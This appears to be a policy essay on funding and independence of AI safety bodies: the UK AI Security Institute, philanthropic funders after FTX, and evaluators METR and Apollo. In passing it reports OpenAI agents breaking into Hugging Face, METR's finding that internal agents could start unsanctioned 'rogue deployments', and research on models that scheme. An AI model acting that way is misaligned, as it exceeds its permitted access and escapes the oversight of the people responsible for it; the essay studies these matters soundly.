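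The institute also houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the scientific evidence on the risks of advanced AI. Governments commissioned the report after Britain's 2023 AI summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Britain funds the secretariat, which organises the writing and review, as part of the institute. DSIT's table has a single line for the institute, so it does not show what the report costs or whether ministers have protected that money.

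Anyone can keep and read the published editions if the secretariat closes. But the report is useful mainly because it is current, and an edition that predates the latest models soon loses its value to a government deciding what to do about them. Another government could host the secretariat, and the new UN scientific panel on AI could take over some of its work. Either would need to persuade the experts and participating countries to follow. The report is currently tied closely to the institute, which also lists Bengio as a member of its advisory board.

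Britain also coordinates the international network of AI safety institutes. Coordination mostly takes staff time to agree on tasks, schedule joint tests and combine results. Singapore could probably take it over, since it led the July 2025 exercise with Britain. Britain's technical contribution would be harder to replace, because the institutes that lead the joint exercises also run the models. If the British institute closed, the network would lose both its coordinator and one of its few experienced testers.

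### A unit that ministers can rename and move

Civil Service World describes the institute as a directorate of DSIT, which makes it part of a government department with no separate legal existence. Parliament did not create it by statute, and it cannot build up its own reserves as a charity can. If ministers stopped its funding, it could continue only for as long as DSIT found money elsewhere.

Budget delays are less of a danger in Britain than in the United States, because a British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and can pass its own budget. That control also makes it easier for the government to change the institute's work.

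Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, he wrote to the responsible committee of MPs that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). He told Parliament the same day that the team had always had these priorities (*Monday 24th February 2025*; Kyle, 2025).

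The institute's later research partly supports him. It still studies whether AI systems behave as intended, how to oversee systems that don't, and how AI could influence people's views, which goes well beyond the crimes and weapons in Kyle's letter. So the change looks more like a shift of emphasis than a redirection like CAISI's. But a list of topics doesn't show how the institute divides its money among them, and Kyle didn't need anyone's consent to change the remit.

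In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT. The institute and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to *Machinery of Government changes*, an official fact sheet from that month. Four months later the institute's website still listed DSIT as its parent department. The move did not interrupt the institute's funding, and the Treasury announced the extra £120 million within about three months of the move.

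The institute had been close to the prime minister for some time. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She stepped back from both posts in September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). An institute with such connections can warn the head of government quickly, which CAISSI failed to do during the disputes over export controls. Such an institute also has more to lose if it embarrasses him.

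The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports of an earlier government plan for a bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the AI Security Institute into an arm's-length body, a public organisation with its own management and more distance from ministers. By late 2026 Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety. Like the American bill to establish CAISSI in statute, such a law could make the AI Security Institute harder to close but would not secure its funding.

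### The debate of late 2026

In April 2026, answering for the government on a parliamentary question about mandatory safety assessments, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that the institute's role was to build evidence about risks and inform government decisions. By October Kanishka Narayan was in the cabinet as AI minister and wanted the institute to do more, including helping to shape technical standards. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison exposes a weakness in the government's position, because the institute has more than a hundred technical experts but no law to enforce. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

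Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) asked that month whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praised the institute's work but listed ten gaps in Britain's safety arrangements, including no statutory powers to access models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no power to halt a release. It argues that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee early access or make a company act when its own assessment is more favourable than the institute's.

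There is a strong case for legal powers to compel access, since companies have withheld it before and could do so again when a test threatens an expensive launch. But the institute now learns things that would be hard to obtain by legal compulsion. Its researchers work closely with developers and see how they build their models, and engineers may speak less freely to an inspector than to a collaborator. The committee wants to protect this cooperation. It also notes that American and Chinese firms, largely beyond Britain's legal reach, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then release it elsewhere first. Parliament could preserve the institute's cooperation with developers and still compel access by giving the legal powers to a separate regulator, which could call on the institute's expertise when a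 company refused to cooperate.

MPs have also had trouble overseeing the institute. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as the same committee was then called, complained that a meeting it had requested in July had still not been confirmed almost two months later. A statute could require the institute to report to Parliament regularly.

On 29 November the institute's directors sent the prime minister a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. They stressed their uncertainty but believed that, on the current course, AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)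 adds that they found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems.

The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a parliamentary committee, and he published it that afternoon. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript, in which the prime minister credits Sunak, from the rival party, with founding the institute. Support from both main parties gives the institute good protection if the government changes. Burnham also proposed four principles for international talks: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification of developers' safety work, and the use of AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts verifying safety work might be based inside the AI companies. If the institute supplied them, it would need more staff and clear rules about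 what they could report.

Britain's treatment of the letter contrasts with the halt on CAISSI's reports, but it is weak evidence that the institute can publish whatever it finds. Burnham had said in September that AI would top the agenda of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and an alarming letter from his own experts helped him make that case. A report that criticised a company whose investment or cooperation ministers wanted would be a harder test of the institute's freedom to publish.

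### Company credits for a biosecurity lab

The government is funding its new AI Biosecurity Lab differently. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, and it will be an independent nonprofit outside the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from two AI companies. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support. Neither company is giving cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*).

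If each pledge counts at full value, the lab has three equal funders and a concentration index of 0.33. If only cash counts, the government is the sole funder and the index is 1. The second figure better indicates whether the lab could survive, because credits can't pay salaries or rent. If the government withdrew, the lab would have up to £200 million of computing but no money for staff to use it. The companies also set the prices of their models, so the credits may cost them much less than the stated value.

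The credits also create dependence on particular products. Scientists who build their tools around one company's model may have to rebuild and recheck them if the company withdraws the model or raises its price after the credits run out. Some models will be especially hard to replace, since companies may restrict advanced biological abilities to trusted users.

The lab could also lose both companies' support at once, because both are American and US export controls broader than the 2026 controls on Anthropic's models could apply to both. Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company, has promised to collaborate on research but says only that it will "look to provide" access to its models. Basecamp Research, a British company, will contribute its own biological models and expertise. The lab could protect itself further by making its tools work with several models,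 including some with downloadable weights, because a supplier cannot switch those models off.

The conflict of interest is milder than it would be at the AI Security Institute, because the lab's first task is to find and treat diseases, not to judge its suppliers' models. The lab could still discover that one of those models helps people make a dangerous pathogen, and would then have to report on a company that provides up to a third of its resources. The government can limit this conflict by leaving tests of biological misuse with the institute, at public expense. The government also hopes to attract philanthropic money, which would make the lab less dependent on the Treasury if donors gave cash for salaries and equipment.

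## Philanthropic funding of AI safety and the collapse of FTX

Private donors pay for much of the AI safety work done outside companies and governments, and a major one, the FTX Future Fund, failed in 2022. The fund was part of the charitable foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and supported AI safety, pandemic prevention and other work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. At its launch in February 2022 it planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year, and by 1 September it had awarded $160 million, as Fortune (2022) reported. Some of the money went out through regranting, in which a funder gives chosen individuals a budget and lets them pick the recipients. This was one method, among others, that the FTX Future Fund (2022) wanted to test.

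According to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund's team announced the same day that they had resigned.

### What grantees lost and what they returned

A person familiar with the fund told Bloomberg News that it never paid about $90 million of the grants it had promised. That is 56% of the $160 million promised by September, but the unpaid share would be smaller if the fund promised more after that. Only part of the loss fell on AI safety, roughly $32 million a year according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay critical of the field's funders.

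Grantees who had already been paid faced a different threat, because a bankrupt company's lawyers can demand the return of some past payments, which is called clawback. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* describes a clawback rule that covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month, though no Future Fund grantee had yet received a formal demand. Gifts made well before the 90-day period were also at risk. According to a lawsuit by FTX's advisers, Stanford University received about $5.5 million in gifts between November 2021 and May 2022. Stanford promised to return all of it after talks with FTX's lawyers, Fortune (2023) reported.

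The possibility of a clawback led some grantees to leave FTX money unspent before anyone had asked for it back. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit working on pandemic preparedness, had received $350,000 in August and told Bloomberg that it had no immediate plans to spend it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, had a grant of $1.25 million. ARC concluded in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that this money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and set it aside to return. The decision was fairly easy because most of the grant was unspent and other supporters were willing to replace it. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, had already spent its FTX money or committed it in contracts. It ran out of cash in early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter.

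Two organisations avoided the problem by turning the fund down. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, declined $7.5 million after checking the offer, and the research organisation MITRE declined $485,000. Neither said why. Most nonprofits couldn't have relied on such checks, since professional investors with far larger research budgets had examined FTX and still invested. Unspent reserves and a second donor protected grantees even if they hadn't foreseen the fraud.

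### How the largest remaining funder responded

On 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in AI safety, announced that it was pausing most new grants in AI safety, biosecurity and related areas for about a month while it decided how much to raise its standards. It kept its existing commitments, considered urgent requests and promised core grantees enough money to avoid harmful disruption. It expected to reject more applications because FTX's grantees would now be competing for the same money. Its own capital had also fallen during the year, partly because Meta's share price fell. Although the two funders' fortunes came from different industries, both shrank in 2022, so Open Philanthropy had less to give as demand rose.

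Open Philanthropy then invited applications from grantees who had lost promised money or wanted to return what they had received. It planned to answer non-urgent applicants within six weeks, or later if a project was close to its new standard. It judged them like any other applicants, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. A staff member said Open Philanthropy did not expect to run a programme guaranteeing grantees against clawbacks.

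That was quick for a foundation, but an organisation with a month's reserves could still have run out of money while it waited. The total value of the rescue is unclear. Open Philanthropy later recorded $753,162 for individuals who had to change career plans after the collapse, and listed grants to organisations separately. The offer to take over good projects was selective, so grantees could not have planned on it as insurance.

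### Who pays now

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money still comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Public figures and estimates from mid-2026 give the following picture of philanthropic giving to AI safety, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
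|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Shares in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
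| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 10 | Several donors |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | Several donors and funds |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | Donors including Coefficient |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 3 | Donations |

The figures for the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund are rough annual estimates, so each fund has the same figure in both years. On these figures, Coefficient supplied 72% of $554 million in 2025 and would supply 56% of about $1.8 billion in 2026. The concentration index would fall from 0.54 to 0.37, raising the effective number of funders from 1.8 to 2.7.

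Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot pass on money from other funders in the table, so adding up all the rows counts some dollars twice. The size of the overlap is unknown, but removing all three organizations changes the index by only about 0.01 in either year.

The $1 billion figure for Coefficient in 2026 is a bigger problem, because AI safety can't receive all of it. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion, about half of it as a one-off allocation to global health charities recommended by GiveWell. The other half also has to cover farm animal welfare, scientific research and the rest of Coefficient's programmes. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also too broad. It is extrapolated from more than $130 million of grants, which Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes as covering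 biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation's zero for 2025 is fair, since WTOP reported that its $40.5 million of grants that December went to community nonprofits for purposes such as AI literacy.

| Calculation | Index, 2025 | Index, 2026 | Effective number, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven funders | 0.54 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Without the three that pass on others' money | 0.55 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
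| Also assuming $600 million from Coefficient and $125 million from the OpenAI Foundation | – | 0.33 | 3.0 |

The $600 million and $125 million are assumptions, chosen to show how much the result depends on the two doubtful figures. The field probably has the equivalent of about three equal funders in 2026, up from fewer than two in 2025. The 2025 index may be too low, because Coefficient's $400 million includes only grants it has made public.

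A field-wide index also does not show how dependent a single grantee can be. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The drop in revenue does not prove that a sponsor left, since an organisation can book a grant in one year and spend it over several. At its 2024 spending of $2.9 million, the remaining assets would have lasted about 27 months, enough to keep it running until it received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025. Without either the reserves or the new grant, Redwood might not have been available in July 2026, when OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

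In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". But a dominant donor can also withdraw support without any crisis. In 2024 Good Ventures left a handful of causes that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise. Even a cut this small could take away nearly all the income of an organisation working on one of those causes.

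### New money from AI shares

Most of the large new sources of money depend on the value of two AI companies. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), the OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and can appoint the company's board. The foundation plans to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and medical research over an unspecified number of years.

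Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put the pledge's value at $112 billion when Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Earlier that year, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated it at $37.8 billion, based on a valuation of $380 billion. The pledge isn't legally binding, and the founders have not named recipients. Many employees also plan to give, but can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

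Anthropic is also creating its own fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, worth $75 billion at the November price, subject to stockholders' approval. It also lets the board add 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. But the company will own the fund outright and plans to keep its AI safety research in-house. Its example of what the fund might support is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. An independent evaluator shouldn't count on this money, and would have an obvious conflict of interest if it accepted any.

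Between 14% and 73% of the giving expected in 2026 depends on AI company shares, depending on which ties are counted. Both figures leave out the three funders that pass on others' money. The lower figure counts only the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is its stake in OpenAI. The higher figure adds Coefficient and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz and Tuna, who fund Coefficient, were early investors in Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, although Moskovitz and Tallinn also have wealth from other companies. If giving by the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose and fell together, the concentration index for 2026 would be 0.57 instead of 0.38. Longview's donors could add to the exposure, but their holdings aren't public.

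Suppose AI shares lose half their value and funders cut their grants in proportion. If only the OpenAI Foundation is exposed, the field loses $125 million, or 7% of its expected income. If half of Coefficient's assets are also in AI shares, its grants fall by a quarter and the total loss is $375 million, or 21%. A foundation can soften the fall by spending more of its endowment, and may do so if its grants are urgently needed. The much larger sums expected after 2026 would be more exposed. TNW traces the widely quoted forecast of about $37 billion a year to an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She assumed that AI founders, employees and the OpenAI Foundation hold $370 billion for charity and spend 10% of it each year, so halving their wealth would halve the forecast.

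TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for checking AI companies just when checking became more important. That would be true if a serious accident caused the fall, or if companies with less money cut their own safety work. It would be less true if shares fell because AI was improving more slowly than investors expected, since slower progress would give evaluators more time.

A crash in AI shares would still be easier for grantees to survive than the collapse of FTX was. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, told Transformer that nobody could claw back past donations of legitimately earned shares. Grantees would lose future income but keep the donations they had already received. FTX had bought a stake in Anthropic, and the sale of that stake for more than $880 million helped repay FTX's customers, according to Fortune (2025).

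### Critics of funders with ties to Anthropic

Critics argue that people who profit from Anthropic's success are paying the organisations meant to judge it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer quotes him as writing that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review its safety claims.

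In a post on X, Bass (2026) goes much further, alleging that the Good Ventures Foundation holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, most of its portfolio, and that the evaluators and journalists it supports therefore cannot let Anthropic fail. No public record confirms the size or location of the holding. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* article reporting that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check whether its shares pay for Coefficient's grants.

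The transfer addresses the charge of personal enrichment but doesn't remove the whole conflict of interest. If the shares pay for grants, a rise in Anthropic's share price gives the foundation more money for its causes, and a damaging safety finding could reduce that amount. Bass's conclusion that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" goes beyond his evidence, since METR told Transformer that it takes no donations from AI companies or their executives. Moskovitz has also publicly criticised the company, saying that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing".

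Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate grants to disclose financial interests and relationships that overlap with their work, including those with family, close friends and past employers, and to update the list at least once a year. These rules cover individual staff, so they would not resolve a conflict that came from a holding in the endowment and affected every grant equally. Disclosing that holding or selling it over time would help more, and selling would also reduce the endowment's exposure to a crash.

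There is little evidence that these ties have changed anyone's decisions. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests by refusing to fund her group, but a funder can also reject a campaign because it disagrees with the strategy. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient's grants. It also describes SaferAI, a group that scores AI companies' safety practices and whose main funder is Tallinn. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, yet has downgraded it three times. The downgrades make simple favouritism less likely, but they can't reveal which questions evaluators left out.

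The same essay calls for safeguards like those in drug research, such as required disclosures and independent review boards. Grantees could adopt some of these on their own, but in March 2026 Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policies on donations from employees of leading AI companies. Anthropic's employees will be free to sell shares from next spring, and such organisations will be better placed if they decide what they will accept before they are offered a large donation.

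### Two funders or one twice as large

The case for creating a second funder like Coefficient, instead of doubling Coefficient's size, is partly that projects could survive the loss of one funder and partly that a second funder would judge grants independently. FTX's collapse gives limited support to the survival argument. FTX's grantees could approach another large funder, but that funder raised its standards and could not replace all the lost funding.

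A second funder can support good projects that the first wrongly rejects. If each wrongly rejects 30% of good projects and their mistakes are independent, both will reject a given good project only 9% of the time. The unilateralist's curse still applies, because a harmful project also gets a second chance of approval. But most AI safety projects that fail waste money without doing harm, so the gain is probably worth the added risk for ordinary research and testing. The balance could change for work that might be dangerous, such as studying how AI could help create a pathogen.

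There is direct evidence that a second funder's judgement helps. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says the foundation was slow to recognise that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, run by a former investment manager, was already supporting some of that work. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety group that closed after Coefficient declined its request for $1 million, described the field as "effectively one big funder". Coefficient may still have been right to decline, because AI companies had meanwhile released features similar to his tools.

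But a second large funder needs experienced people, and the field has only a few dozen grantmakers. In mid-2026 Coefficient had about 70 staff working on AI safety, or one for every $14 million it expected to give. Longview had 13, or one for every $27 million, and the OpenAI Foundation had two, or one for every $125 million. A funder with so few staff will probably hire people from existing funders or follow their recommendations, which would make it more likely to share their mistakes. The OpenAI Foundation has already hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its medical research grants. Berger says that Coefficient shares notes with the foundation but is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

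Expanding one organisation is also difficult. Coefficient roughly doubled its total giving between 2025 and 2026, but largely by giving much more to GiveWell, which chooses the final recipients. In AI safety, Coefficient would have to find and assess many more projects itself. A second funder would be most valuable if its money came from outside AI and its staff came from outside the current group of grantmakers. A fund backed by Anthropic's founders and staffed by former Coefficient employees would have a separate budget but would add little independence.

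### Matching offers and pooled funds

Coefficient agrees that the field needs more funders. It acknowledges holding a "concentrated share" of philanthropic funding and says that others could correct its blind spots. It also says that Good Ventures chooses not to support some good projects, including some work by conservative policy groups. A right-leaning group gains credibility from right-leaning donors, and one working on European policy gains it from European donors, so more money from Good Ventures can't always substitute for theirs. For such reasons, Coefficient estimates that it can usually offer new donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next AI safety grant. Coefficient is seeking donors, but its estimate is reasonable given the gaps it describes.

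Coefficient Giving usually advises donors individually rather than pooling their money, and in October 2025 it was advising more than 20 on AI safety. It also directs them to pooled funds, such as the Tactical Opportunities Fund and those run by Longview, in which one team distributes many donors' money. Pooling makes giving easier for donors with little time to study the field. It also protects grantees if any one donor leaves, but they still depend on a single team's judgement. Since taking its current name, Coefficient Giving has opened funds of its own to outside donors. This spreads the financial risk, but the same staff still make the decisions.

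Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want to get only a minority of their income from any one source, such as Good Ventures. This limit creates an implicit match. If a grantee caps Good Ventures' share at half, each dollar from other donors lets it accept one more dollar from Good Ventures. With a cap of one third, each outside dollar lets it accept only 50 cents more. In general, a cap of c lets it accept c/(1 − c) more dollars for each outside dollar. Coefficient has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

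A strict cap on one funder's share of the budget magnifies the loss of other funding. Suppose an organisation with a 50% cap receives $2 million from Good Ventures and $2 million from others. If it loses $1 million of the outside money, it also has to give up $1 million from Good Ventures, and its income falls from $4 million to $2 million. A grantee can avoid this by averaging the limit over several years, or by letting its main funder exceed the limit for a fixed period while it looks for other funding to replace what it lost.

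## Independent evaluators: METR and Apollo Research

METR and Apollo Research both test models from the leading AI developers, but they fund themselves differently. METR is funded mainly by donations and refuses payment from AI companies. Apollo asks its clients to pay a market price, and in January 2026 it became a for-profit company with outside investors. Both still depend on developers, who decide which unreleased models an evaluator may see and can hire away the few people able to test them.

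### METR's donors

METR studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that set aside its FTX grant, and became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. METR's first institutional-scale funding came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put its share at about $17 million of the $38 million for a joint programme with the research organisation RAND. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

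On its website, METR thanks more than a dozen supporters by name, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, Longview's pooled funds and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. The list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell from it how concentrated the income is. If one donor had promised $50 million of the $71 million, the concentration index for that money would be at least about 0.5, however many others contributed.

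METR's list of supporters also gives no annual budget, but its staff numbers are enough for a rough estimate. METR names 25 technical and seven operations employees, besides its leaders and policy staff. At $350,000 each, the Institute for Progress's figure for CAISSI, those 32 people would cost $11.2 million a year, and $71 million would pay for them for more than six years. Because METR competes with AI companies for staff, twice that cost is probably more realistic, and the money would then last about three years, or less if METR hires more people.

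METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it has tightened its rule on donations from their employees. In an undated appeal in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations made or directed by frontier companies' employees. It could therefore miss out on large donations once Anthropic's employees can give away their shares.

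The rule does not cover investors. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists a 2025 grant of $548,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including matching money, and names Jaan Tallinn as the source. Tallinn is an early investor in Anthropic, not an employee. The grant is less than 1% of the money METR raised in 2026, so losing it would hardly matter. A large gift from someone with similar holdings would be a more serious conflict, and the rule would allow that too.

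METR accepts "significant free tokens" from AI companies. Tokens are the small units of text that companies use to measure and charge for model use. METR has not put a price on them. For comparison, *Financial Transparency*, from the research training programme MATS, values the programme's free access to two OpenAI products at $120,000. METR may well use more, since it tests many models in long experiments. If the companies stopped giving it tokens, METR could use donations to buy access to released models, but not to unreleased ones.

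### Apollo's move to fees and investors

Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It launched in May 2023 without a charity of its own, so donors gave to its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, a charity that received and held money for it. Apollo Research told donors that Rethink Priorities passed on the whole amount. A fiscal sponsor lets a new group accept tax-deductible gifts quickly, but the group depends on the sponsor's accounts and legal status.

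Open Philanthropy gave Apollo Research an early grant (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*), and the British government's institute contracted Apollo to develop tests for deception. Apollo was still appealing for donations in its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024). In December 2024, it sought recurring commitments of at least $1 million from donors, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

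By November 2025, Apollo generally asked the parties it worked for to pay fair market value. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars payment that depends on the result and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from taking part in evaluating it. Beyond these fees, Apollo refuses grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules prevent a company from openly buying a good result, but Apollo still has an interest in being hired again.

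Two months later, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It argued that a nonprofit could not meet the growing demand for its work. The new company bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside firm, so that charitable money would not subsidise investors. The investment firm 50Y led the first funding round, and nine others joined. Philanthropy still pays for Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

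To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. If the board grows to six, Apollo will reserve a second seat in the same way. The announcement mentions no veto, and without one the other directors could outvote a mission director.

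Apollo's published work suggests how concentrated its fees could be. Its *Scheming research* lists 16 entries on developers' new models between August 2024 and July 2026, twelve on OpenAI's, three on Anthropic's and one on Meta's. If each had earned the same fee, the concentration index would be 0.60, equivalent to having 1.7 equal customers. The real figure could be quite different, because Apollo may not have charged for its early work and has had other clients. But few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that depends on their fees can't easily replace one of them.

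In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The entry gives no reason, but the case shows that a developer can't assume Apollo will give it a verdict it can publish.

### Access on the developer's terms

A developer that doesn't pay an evaluator can still decide much of what the evaluator sees and publishes. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the reasoning the model writes before answering, and confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission,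 but could not have made them highly robust.

The pilot allowed any company to withdraw silently before it approved the release of its information, so readers could not have told a company that withdrew from one that never joined. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR reported a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected these terms and its later decisions. It challenged relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful author would drop weak claims anyway, but customers and regulators could have used a comparison of the companies' safety. The pilot was still better than earlier arrangements in which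 METR had to submit certain reports for approval. This time the companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date but could not veto it.

Developers also control the timetable. Outside testers' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days, and a short test leaves little time to fix a faulty experiment and rerun it. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026 although the UK AI Security Institute had been unable to test properly whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own campaign of outside testing had confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only the company's word for this.

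Access has improved since METR's early work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes informal pilots without formal access commitments. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team was receiving employee-like access. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

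The first results show the value and limits of this access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's account of it.

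METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for risks from AI that automates AI research. This disagreement is evidence against the suspicion that an evaluator with privileged access will simply endorse its host. It doesn't answer the objection in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR.

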